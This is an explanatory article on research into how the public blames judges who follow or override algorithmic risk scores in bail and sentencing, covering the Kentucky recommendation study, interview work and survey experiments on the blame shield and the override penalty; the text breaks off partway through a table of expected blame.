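# How people judge judges who consult, follow or override algorithmic advice

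## What advice do judges get from algorithms, and what do observers rate?

Algorithmic advice is a score, recommendation, research result or draft that software gives a judge, who still makes the final decision. In criminal courts it is usually a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. More recently, some judges have begun using generative AI, software that writes text on request, to look up law and occasionally to draft documents.

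Psychologists, political scientists and legal scholars study public opinion of judges who receive algorithmic advice, mostly by describing a judge to members of the public and asking them to rate what the judge did. The ratings depend on the kind of advice described, whether the judge followed it, how the case turned out, and exactly what the researchers asked.

### Risk scores

A risk assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), one of two American tools that come up repeatedly in the research, is a commercial product that scores each defendant from 1 to 10. Its maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. When New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked a version for probation cases, 9.1% of people who scored 1 had a later arrest, compared with 64.1% of people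 who scored 10. The score therefore helps predict arrest, but more than a third of people who scored 10 had no later arrest.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simpler, and its scoring rules are public. APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, explains them in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charges and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags a raised risk of violence.

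These scores become a recommendation only through a grid called a Release Conditions Matrix, which matches them to a presumed level of release. Each jurisdiction is supposed to write its own. In an example from APPR on the website of Fresno County, California, a defendant who scores 1 for missing court and 2 for new arrest gets release on recognizance, meaning on a promise to return to court. Scores of 5 and 6 lead to release with pretrial services. The *PSA Scoring App* can do the arithmetic, apply the local grid and prepare the report. The grid does not include detention. According to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, the law determines who is eligible for detention, and the grid applies only once the judge has decided on release.

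The advice in experiments is often blunter than the advice real judges get. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used 100 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and converted COMPAS scores of 1 to 5 into "grant bail" and scores of 6 to 10 into "deny bail". Defendants with scores of 5 and 6 therefore received opposite advice, although they differ by only one step on the scale. Choosing the cut-off is a value judgment, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on these tools. A lower cut-off labels more harmless people as dangerous, and a higher one misses more people who will reoffend.

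The same review reports that, across studies of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, accuracy measured by the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a defendant who goes on to reoffend than to one who does not, and guessing would get 0.5. The tools therefore make enough errors that stories in which a judge follows the advice and regrets it are realistic. Stories about judges who reject the advice are realistic too, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report high rates of override. They conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

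Most of these tools use fairly old statistical methods, and the PSA is essentially a points table. Yet Lima and colleagues told participants that the court was using an "artificial intelligence (AI) program". People reading that phrase in 2021 probably pictured a different machine than they would in 2026, which is one reason to note when each experiment was run.

### Research tools and drafts

The most useful figures on American judges and generative AI come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Northwestern University researchers with the New York City Bar Association. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a short questionnaire to 502 federal judges chosen at random from a list of 1,738, and 112 replied.

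More than 60% of those judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Among the 110 judges who answered the question about how they used AI, the most common use was legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Five judges (4.5%) used AI to inform decisions, and two (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Two judges ticked "make decisions", though it is unclear what they meant by it.

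The headline figure is less reliable than it looks. Later in the questionnaire, 51% of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of them had already reported using one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly. Some may have forgotten, and others may not count an AI feature inside Westlaw, the legal database, as "using AI".

The response rate of 22.3% also limits the survey. Random selection makes the list of 502 judges a fair cross-section of the federal bench, but they chose whether to answer. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for the whole sample, which covers only random sampling error. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used AI, the true share of users among the 502 would be about 14%; if all of them had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but the direction of the error is unknown, because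 enthusiasts may have been keener to reply, or users may have preferred to keep quiet. The survey is good evidence that AI use is common in federal chambers and that routine use is less so. It cannot give precise estimates of rare uses such as drafting opinions, and with six replies from appeals judges, it provides almost no evidence about that group. It also leaves out state judges, who are the majority of judges in the country.

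Judges may not know about all the AI use in their own chambers. They reported somewhat more use of AI for research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and a few said they did not know what their staff used. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

A risk score predicts a future event, so observers can later compare it with what the defendant did. No later event shows whether a summary of case law or a draft order was right, unless someone finds an invented citation or a higher court reverses the ruling. This difference matters for blame, and it makes risk scores easier to use in experiments about judges who turn out to be wrong.

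### Follow or override, good outcome or bad

A judge follows advice by deciding in line with it and overrides it by deciding against it. Either choice can end well or badly, and the table shows the four basic cases for a judge who releases a defendant before trial.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge follows** | The tool recommends release. The defendant comes back to court and commits no crime. | The tool recommends release. The defendant commits a new crime. |
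| **Judge overrides** | The tool recommends detention. The defendant comes back to court and commits no crime. | The tool recommends detention. The defendant commits a new crime. |

Most of the argument about blame concerns the right-hand column. According to the blame shield hypothesis, observers blame a judge less for a mistake made by following an algorithm than for the same mistake made without advice. According to the override penalty hypothesis, they blame a judge more for a mistake made by overriding an algorithm than for one made without advice. Testing either hypothesis requires a fifth case, in which a judge makes the same mistake without advice. Otherwise, a researcher who finds more blame for overriding than for following cannot tell whether following reduced blame, overriding increased it, or both.

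The table also shows that when the outcome is bad, the advice was wrong if the judge followed it and right if the judge overrode it. So no experiment with a simple choice between release and detention can hold the decision and outcome fixed while separating whether the judge followed the advice from whether the advice was right.

All four cells involve release because observers can punish a mistaken release far more easily than a mistaken detention. If a judge frees someone who then hurts a stranger, there is a victim and there may be news coverage, but if a judge jails someone who would have behaved and come back for trial, usually nobody finds out, because the person never had the chance to show it. Researchers can supply this missing information in a written scenario. Every participant in the experiments by Lima and colleagues read about defendants who did not get bail and who committed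 no crime in the next two years. The scenarios in the advice experiment never included an override, because the Florida data did not record what the judges decided and the researchers wrote that the judge had followed the advice every time.

### Blame, credit, legitimacy and fairness

Blame is an observer's rating of how far someone is at fault for a bad outcome, and credit is a rating of how far someone deserves praise for a good one. Lima and colleagues measured both by asking people how far they agreed with a statement, on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The blame statement was that the person or program "should be blamed for the violation of the rights of the defendant", and the credit statement was that they "should be praised for the protection of the rights of the defendant". Other participants read versions about preventing new crimes.

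Blame in this sense is narrower than cause. An observer can agree that a judge's decision led to a crime and still think the judge did nothing wrong. Lima and colleagues therefore asked separately about cause, blame and the duty to pay compensation. In their experiment on advice, participants rated the adviser, either an AI program or another human judge, and not the judge who made the decision. Those results cannot show whether participants would have judged the deciding judge less harshly.

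Perceived legitimacy is how far observers think a judge or court has the right to decide and deserves to be obeyed. People can see a judge as legitimate even when they dislike a particular ruling. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, asked, "How legitimate do you believe the judge's decision-making process was?" Answers ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

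Perceived procedural fairness is how fair observers think the decision-making process was, apart from the outcome. Someone who loses a case may still feel that the judge listened, was unbiased and got the facts right. Fine and colleagues asked, "How fair do you believe the judge's decision-making process was?" This matters to courts because earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia start from that finding and describe a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see the same decision as less fair when a machine makes it than when a human judge does. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) test whether the gap narrows under a hybrid procedure, in which a human judge reviews an algorithmic recommendation and keeps final authority.

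The measures overlap more than the definitions do. The two questions from Fine and colleagues differ by a single word, and one item on their legitimacy scale is "Judges are fair and impartial". Their fairness score also combines the question about the judge in the story with three statements about judges in general. A short story about one judge is unlikely to change anyone's view of judges in general much, so a combined score like this may understate how strongly people reacted to that judge.

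### How the experiments work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers write several versions of a short story that differ in one or two details, give each participant a version at random, and compare the ratings. Fine and colleagues recruited 1,800 Americans online, half for stories about bail and half for stories about sentencing. Each person read about a judge who relied entirely on expertise, one who also consulted an AI tool, or one who relied entirely on the tool.

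Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes. If people could pick their story, those who distrust computers might avoid the AI versions, and the ratings would reflect the readers as much as the judge. With random assignment, each group should contain about the same mix of sceptics, enthusiasts, liberals and conservatives, so a clear difference in average ratings most likely comes from the story. Some researchers instead show each person several stories; Lima and colleagues showed each participant eight. This collects more data from fewer people, but participants who see an AI adviser and then a human one can guess what the study is about and may adjust their answers.

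Even with random assignment, the situation is artificial. Participants spend a few minutes on an invented judge and have nothing at stake. They don't see news coverage of the case or argue about it with neighbours. Differences in ratings between versions of a story are more trustworthy than the level of any single rating.

To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the answers (the standard deviation). By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The legitimacy ratings from Fine and colleagues give a worked example. The judge who relied on expertise averaged 3.32, and the judge who also consulted the AI tool averaged 3.24. The spread was about 0.405 in both groups, so:

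d = (3.32 − 3.24) / 0.405 ≈ 0.2

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random reader of the expertise story gives a higher rating than a random reader of the AI-assisted story about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For a d of 0.8, the figure is about 71%. With roughly 600 people per version, even the smaller difference is statistically significant by the usual tests, so an effect on a judge's reputation can be significant even if most observers would barely notice it.

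## Why might an algorithm protect a judge who follows it and expose one who overrides it?

A risk score stays in the case file. If the defendant later commits a crime, a judge who followed the score can cite it in defence of the decision, while critics can cite it against a judge who overrode it. Harry Surden, a law professor who writes about AI, bases an argument about judges' incentives on this difference.

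Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, people can check the record and see that the judge disregarded what looks like a precise forecast. Following the recommendation is safer because the judge can point to the score as the reason for the decision. A judge who foresees this criticism and wants to avoid it therefore has a motive to follow the advice, even when the judge's own assessment of the defendant is better. Surden objects that the score looks more precise than it is, and that responsibility shifts from the judge to the system and, where a company owns the tool, from a public official to a private firm.

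In 2021, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill. Critics argued in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Although the district attorney was a prosecutor and not a judge, critics used the score just as Surden describes.

The argument is that judges who follow the advice get a blame shield and judges who reject it face an override penalty. Either effect could exist without the other. Surden's scenario mostly illustrates the penalty, because the tool recommends detention and a judge who detains needs little protection from blame. The shield matters when the tool recommends release, the judge agrees, and the defendant commits a crime.

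### Expected blame

The incentive is easiest to see as a sum. The blame a judge can expect from a choice is the chance that the choice turns out to be a mistake, multiplied by the blame for that mistake:

expected blame = chance of error × blame per error

A hypothetical judge has information about a defendant that the tool lacks. Following the tool's advice would be a mistake 25% of the time, and overriding it 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if the judge wants only to avoid blame.

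| Blame for an error after following / overriding | Expected blame if the judge follows | Expected blame if the judge overrides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 (no shield, no penalty) | 1.25 | 1.00 | Override |
| 4 / 5 (shield only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Either |
| 5 / 7 (penalty only) | 1.25 | 1.40 | Follow |
| 4 / 7 (shield and penalty) | 1.00 | 1.40 | Follow |

Suppose that over 1,000 similar cases, a judge would make 250 mistakes by following the algorithm and 200 by overriding it. If the penalty for a mistake is 5 units either way, the judge overrides, which is also the more accurate choice. If the penalty is 4 units after following and 7 after overriding, the judge follows and makes 50 more mistakes.

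If following the tool would be wrong 25% of the time and overriding it 20%, the judge switches to following once a mistaken override draws more than 1.25 times as much blame as a mistaken agreement. So a small difference in blame can decide a case where the judge's own view is only slightly better than the tool's. If overriding would be wrong only 5% of the time, a mistaken override would have to draw more than five times as much blame before the judge followed the tool.

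A bail hearing is more lopsided than this. Detention is always one of the two choices, and its mistakes are nearly invisible, so a judge who thought only about public blame would detain almost everyone. Judges don't, so something must also deter them from detaining people, such as a full jail, the law's preference for release, or conscience. A study of bail in Kentucky starts from a model that includes such a deterrent.

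### Kentucky's experiment with recommendations

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), economist Alex Albright assumes that a judge weighs the expected downsides of two choices. Demanding money bail may leave the defendant in jail, which the judge would rather avoid. Releasing the defendant without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, may lead to a new arrest or a missed court date, which makes the judge look foolish. If the defendant pays money bail and then misbehaves, the judge is no worse off, because the harsh choice looks right in hindsight.

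An example with invented numbers shows how a recommendation could change a judge's decision. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and each detention is a loss of 1 unit to the judge, so the expected loss is 0.5. Suppose lenient bail leads to misconduct 20% of the time, with a loss of 3 units, so the expected loss is 0.6. The judge demands money bail. Now suppose an official recommendation favours lenient bail, and the judge loses only 2 units if misconduct occurs after following it. The expected loss from leniency falls to 0.4, so the judge stops demanding money, although the defendant's risk has not changed.

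This is hard to test because courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together. If judges then change their decisions, it may be because they learned something about the defendants or because they gained protection from blame. Kentucky introduced the two separately. From March 2011, its courts used a 12-question checklist that gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of booking, described the case, and could mention whether the risk level was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge decided within minutes and never heard the exact score.

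In June 2011, a new state law recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law recommended lenient bail in about 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting it to only 32% of defendants.

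If recommendations matter only because they carry information about risk, the law should not have changed bail decisions, since judges could already hear the risk levels. If recommendations also protect judges from blame for leniency, lenient bail should have become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for the rest.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases and found the second pattern. The rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the starting level of 31%. The comparison with high-risk defendants removes the effect of any general change in judges' mood that month.

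Defendants near the line between moderate and high risk allow a closer comparison. A defendant with 13 points got the recommendation and one with 14 did not, though their risk was nearly the same. After the law, being just under the line raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Some of that gap had other causes. Judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just over the line more often had a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation. Since 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

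The law also made officers mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Being labelled low instead of moderate raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a rise of 30–40% for marginal cases.

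In a draft dated March 2024, Albright gave a higher figure for marginal cases, a rise of 50%. McKay (2025) also gives 50% in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In Albright's April 2025 version, 50% is the unadjusted rise for all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, so it is an upper limit on the recommendation's effect.

The most persuasive check is on people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges can see that such people are low risk without a checklist, yet the rate of lenient bail for this group also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

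### Did the judges want cover?

Albright infers from these numbers, by elimination, that blame played a role. The judges learned little or nothing new about the defendants, but they became more lenient exactly where the law recommended it, so the recommendation must have changed the consequences they faced for being lenient. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

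It is hard to explain the misdemeanour result by saying that judges had discovered who was dangerous. The argument that the recommendation gave them cover is weaker, because a recommendation can also influence judges in other ways. They may have thought they ought to do what lawmakers asked, taken the law as a sign that the public wanted fewer people in jail, or found it easier to go along than to give even a short reason for not doing so. Each of these would also produce more lenient bail below 14 points and no change above. Albright used court records, which don't measure what judges feared, and says only that the results are "consistent with" reduced liability. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website is even less specific, referring to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

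The source of the cover also matters. The checklist was in use both before and after June 2011, but judges had the statute only afterwards. A Kentucky judge under attack could then say that the elected legislature had recommended release, which is a much better defence than saying that software had. In Albright's other example of judges deflecting blame, they also cited the law. Court observers in New York City heard judges say that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. If cover explains the Kentucky results, they show that judges value political backing for a lenient decision. A score from a private company, with no statute behind it, might protect a judge much less.

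Albright also had less than three months of usable data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its checklist in March 2011, so the estimate of the old gap at the 14-point line is noisy. The law ran to about 150 pages and changed other things, including which minor offences led to arrest, so Albright dropped the offences for which police were now supposed to issue a citation.

### Judges override all the time

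Judges often override the algorithm, even in Kentucky, which suggests that following it is not always the safe choice. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright reported that 46% of white defendants and 36.7% of Black defendants got lenient bail after the law took effect. If judges had followed every recommendation, the figures would have been 94.8% and 91.5%. So judges must have rejected at least half of the recommendations for lenient bail for white defendants, and about 60% of those for Black defendants.

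In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, with rates of 12% for recommendations to release and 54% for recommendations to detain.

That last number is awkward for Surden's argument, because releasing someone the tool recommended detaining is the act that is supposed to ruin a judge, and these judges seem to have done it more often than not. They were taking a real risk, since defendants released against the advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested or miss court than those released in line with it.

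Some of the "overrides" behind the 54% figure are cases in which the judge set money bail and the defendant paid it, because Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as released if they got out at any point before trial. A judge in such a case has a partial defence, having required bail.

A high override rate doesn't show that judges feel no pressure, either. Testing the hypotheses requires knowing how often judges would have overridden the tool if following and overriding it carried the same blame. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. The risk score changed at the same place, so the recommendation may not explain the whole drop, but judges were clearly responding to something in the report. Kentucky's judges, too, rejected most of the recommendations for lenient bail and still became much more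 lenient because of them.

Fear of blame can even cause overrides. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation to release runs almost no risk of a visible mistake. Some judges in the mid-Atlantic city became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues treat this as overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests it could also reflect fear of public scrutiny. The data fit both explanations, and in either case the recommendation to release was not enough to reassure the judges.

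Other field studies suggest that the advice has limited influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the first randomised trial of a risk tool, the PSA, in real courts. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without the tool. The reviewers found no sign that judges rely too heavily on such advice, and they cite a study in which its influence shrank over time.

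A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms built on risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. The first finding contradicts Albright less than it seems to, because Albright measured whether judges demanded money. Many people who owe bail pay it and go home, so judges can demand money less often without greatly reducing the number of people in jail. But the variation between judges is a problem for any simple account of incentives, because judges in the same state could cite the same statute and some used it far more than others.

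The invented judge in the table was more accurate than the tool, but few real judges are. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. When they overrode the advice, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. An incentive to follow the algorithm would have prevented mistakes by most of these judges, but it would have done harm in the cases of the other 10%, who made good use of information the tool lacked. People who see only one case cannot tell which kind of judge they are looking at, so public blame can discourage good overrides as well as bad ones.

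### Citing the score when it helps

In Surden's argument, the judge chooses between the tool's answer and the judge's own. Judges can also decide as they like and mention the score only when it supports their decision.

Sociologist Sino Esthappan found much of this in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). He interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, and spent 50 hours watching bail hearings in one of them. Judges opened most of those hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. They cited the score when it suited their decision, and otherwise said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief reason.

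The judges said they feared publicity. One described the "worst nightmare" of releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that could put them in the paper tomorrow. They saw no comparable danger in detaining someone who would have behaved if released. Esthappan concludes that judges face no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggests, and that they use scores selectively to justify punitive decisions and to shift responsibility to the tool.

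The published interviews support the word "selectively" better than the word "punitive". The plainest account of a judge using a score as cover concerns leniency. The judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, said that when a victim wants someone locked up and the score is favourable, "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" for going against the victim's wishes. In the clearest example of harshness, the judge did not use the score as cover. She detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, and Esthappan observed her tell the court that the charge outweighed the score.

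These two cases fit judges' incentives. A low score gives judges the excuse they need to release someone, but they can also dismiss it, because they need no excuse to detain. If judges generally behave this way, the override penalty affects only lenient overrides, and advice to release will change fewer decisions than reformers hope.

Interviews are good for learning how judges explain themselves, but they don't reliably show how often judges do something. The 27 judges made up 44% of those assigned to bail hearings in the four courts, a high share for such a study, but they agreed to take part and may be unusually reflective or unusually critical of the tools. Esthappan did not measure whether citing a score changed case outcomes, and an interview can't establish whether Hall would have released the same people without a score.

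Interviews and court records don't show whether following an algorithm protects judges from blame. Albright infers from bail decisions that judges expect less blame when they follow a recommendation, and some of the judges in Esthappan's study talk as if they do. They could be wrong. The public might think a judge who points to a score is making excuses, or might admire one who overruled an algorithm and was unlucky. A false belief about blame would still affect who goes to jail, because judges act on the blame they expect. To find out whether the belief is true, researchers need to ask the people who would blame the judges.

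## Is a judge blamed less for following an algorithm, or more for overriding it?

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this in two survey experiments with Americans, reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. Participants read about a judge who had released a defendant who then killed someone, and rated how much the judge was to blame. Following an algorithm's advice did not reduce the blame in either experiment. In the first, participants blamed the judge slightly more for either following or overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone. In the second, neither difference was statistically significant.

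### One drunk driver, seven stories

In the study's story, a judge sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation instead of prison. The driver then causes another drunk-driving accident, which kills a pedestrian. The researchers wrote the story with a law enforcement professional who had spent more than 20 years evaluating defendants for judges. It closely resembles Surden's example of a judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice, although the researchers did not know of that example when they designed the study.

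In one version, the judge decides alone. In the other six, the judge gets advice from an algorithm "designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts", from an experienced probation officer, or from both. The judge chooses probation in every version, and so follows advice to give probation and overrides advice to give prison. The death is also the same in all seven versions. Because one group read about a judge without advice, the researchers could test the blame shield and the override penalty separately.

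Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal"). Ozer and colleagues publicly registered their predictions before analysing the data. They predicted that following the algorithm would reduce blame and overriding it would increase blame. They also predicted that a probation officer's advice would protect the judge from blame about as well as an algorithm's, and that the two together would protect the judge best.

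Study 1 combined two samples. In June 2021, the researchers recruited 1,500 people through Lucid, an online survey marketplace, and kept the 923 who passed attention checks. The other sample was 1,842 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago. For Study 2, in March 2022, the researchers used Lucid again and kept 1,423 of 3,656 people. They used only three versions of the story this time: the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it.

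### More blame either way

In Study 1, participants blamed the judge who followed the algorithm roughly 0.8 points more on the ten-point question than the judge who decided alone, and the judge who overrode it roughly 0.5 points more. These differences are about 9% and 6% of the whole scale.

The 9% increase contradicts the blame shield hypothesis, while the 6% increase fits the override penalty hypothesis. But this penalty does not create the incentive that worried Surden, because a judge who has already received a score can no longer choose to have no advice and can only follow or override it. Blame ratings for those two choices did not differ significantly, and the rating for following was the higher one.

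Blame rose by 5.3% to 9% across all six kinds of advice (Cohen's d of 0.16 to 0.28). If the ratings follow a bell curve, then even with the largest increase, a random reader of the advice story would blame the judge more than a random reader of the no-advice story only about 58% of the time. Participants were also no less willing to vote for the judge, which matters more to an elected judge than a blame rating out of ten.

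It made no significant difference whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both, so a general dislike of algorithms cannot explain the extra blame. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less.

Following or overriding the algorithm added more to the judge's blame among participants who identified more strongly as Republicans. People who trusted algorithms seemed to add less blame when the judge followed one, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, following an algorithm could start to protect judges from blame as public trust in algorithms grows. Both studies took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they cannot show whether this has happened.

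### People who trust experts punish overrides

In Study 2, the differences were in the same direction as before but smaller, and neither was significant. Ozer and colleagues had also asked participants how much they distrusted seven kinds of experts, because an average near zero can hide groups of people who react in opposite ways.

When the judge decided alone, people who trusted experts assigned about as much blame as people who didn't. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed the algorithm, the most trusting assigned about 17% less blame than the least trusting, but the overall trend was slight and not significant.

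This pattern makes sense if people think of an algorithm as a kind of expert. Someone who respects experts will see the override as arrogant, while someone who distrusts them may think the judge used independent judgment and was unlucky. Only the most trusting participants, a minority of the sample, blamed a judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone, which would explain why the average penalty was so small.

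The researchers could randomly assign only the stories, so trust in experts may not itself cause the pattern. People who trust experts probably also differ from others in their politics and schooling, and these differences could explain it. Still, the pattern suggests that Surden's fear may be justified for some judges. A judge criticized mostly by lawyers, officials and newspaper editors may face a larger penalty than the public average, if those critics trust experts more than most people do.

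### Abdication

Ozer and colleagues also tested whether following the algorithm would increase blame because people expect more accuracy from a judge who has expert help, and so are angrier about a mistake. Study 2 did not support this explanation. Participants who expected more accuracy blamed the judge more, but reading that the judge had followed an algorithm did not raise their expectations.

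The other explanation is abdication, the impression that the judge let the algorithm decide. Participants rated how far the decision reflected the judge's evaluation or the adviser's, and whose it should have reflected. Those who read about a judge following the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who said this assigned more blame. In their comments, participants often insisted that judging was the judge's job, and one wrote, "they hold the office".

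To estimate how much of the effect passed through this opinion, the researchers used mediation analysis, which multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = change in the opinion caused by following × change in blame associated with the opinion

Ozer and colleagues estimated that the opinion that "the judge should have used more personal judgment" accounted for extra blame equal to 1.7% of the blame scale (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 3.0%). This was about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, if following the algorithm moves people 10 points towards that opinion, and each point goes with 0.2 points more blame, then the opinion accounts for 2 points of the extra blame.

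The researchers give several reasons for caution. Random assignment covers only the first number in the multiplication. The researchers did not randomly assign the opinion that the judge should have used more personal judgment, so something else may produce both that opinion and the blame. For example, a participant who was furious about the pedestrian's death might answer every question about the judge harshly. The researchers also acknowledge that hindsight may have affected the answers, since participants knew how the case ended, and they report signs that the estimate was not very robust.

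The 66% figure is even less reliable than the 1.7%, because it is a share of a total effect that was not distinguishable from zero in Study 2. The two figures imply a total of about 2.6% of the scale, or a quarter of a point on the ten-point question. If the true total were 5%, the same indirect effect would be a third of it, and if the true total were zero, a percentage would be meaningless.

Answers to the question are also hard to interpret. A judge who agrees with an algorithm may have reached the same conclusion independently, in which case relying more on personal judgment would have changed nothing. Participants who said the judge should have relied more on personal judgment may have meant that the judge gave in to the algorithm, or only that the judge should have got the decision right. Abdication is a plausible explanation, but testing it properly would require randomly varying whether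 participants believe the judge gave in, for instance by telling some of them that the judge had reached a decision before opening the algorithm's report.

### Does "not significant" mean no difference?

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps tell these apart because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

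In Study 2, following the algorithm increased blame by 2.6% of the scale, with a rough interval, calculated from the published figures, from a decrease of about 1.5% to an increase of about 7%. This calculation assumes that the three groups were equal, with about 474 people each, and that the blame ratings had a spread of about 32% of the scale, which the results of Study 1 imply. The margin of error for the difference between two groups is then about 4% of the scale.

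Study 2 is good evidence against a blame shield of any useful size, at least in this story. The largest shield consistent with the data would lower the judge's blame by less than a sixth of a point out of ten. The evidence against an override penalty is much weaker, and the penalty was significant in Study 1. In Study 2, the estimated penalty was positive but not significant, which places it between zero and about 4%. With the same margin of error, the true penalty could be as high as 8%.

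Ozer and colleagues also support their conclusion by calculating that the probability of a significant result in the opposite direction was 1.1% for following the algorithm and 0.8% for overriding it. This kind of calculation assumes a true effect of a certain size and direction, so it can't establish the direction, and the figures are not the chance that following really reduces blame.

The attention checks removed 38% of the Lucid participants in Study 1 and 61% in Study 2. Excluding people after assigning the stories could make the groups less comparable, because one story may lose more careless readers than another. Ozer and colleagues write that those in Study 2 "passed the attention check and participated in the study", which suggests that the check came first. But the people who remained are unusually careful readers. Many voters learn about a judge's mistake from a headline, and inattentive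 people may respond to "judge ignored computer warning" differently from people who have read the whole story.

The timing of the first sample is a smaller problem. The researchers collected it just before they preregistered their predictions, because they had planned it as a pilot. They report that they didn't look at the data until afterwards, though readers can't verify this. But preregistration mainly prevents researchers from inventing predictions to fit their results, and these results went against most of the predictions. The AmeriSpeak data arrived four months after preregistration, and the two samples gave similar results.

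A more serious weakness is that the stories with advice also differed in wording from the story without it. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the answers may be sensitive to such details. The shield and the penalty are both measured against the judge who decides alone, so a quirk in that story's wording would distort both. It would matter less for the comparison between following and overriding, where the stories are nearly identical.

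### What this does to the judge's incentives

The judge in the earlier invented example would be wrong 25% of the time by following the algorithm and 20% of the time by overriding it. That judge has a reason to follow it only if people blame the judge more than 1.25 times as much for a mistaken override as for a mistaken agreement.

The differences in blame come from Study 1. Comparing them also requires a baseline for how much people blame a judge who errs without advice, so the table uses three assumed values on a scale from 0 to 100.

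| Blame without advice (assumed) | Blame per error, following / overriding | Expected blame if the judge follows | Expected blame if the judge overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39 / 36 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 59 / 56 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| 70 | 79 / 76 | 19.8 | 15.2 |

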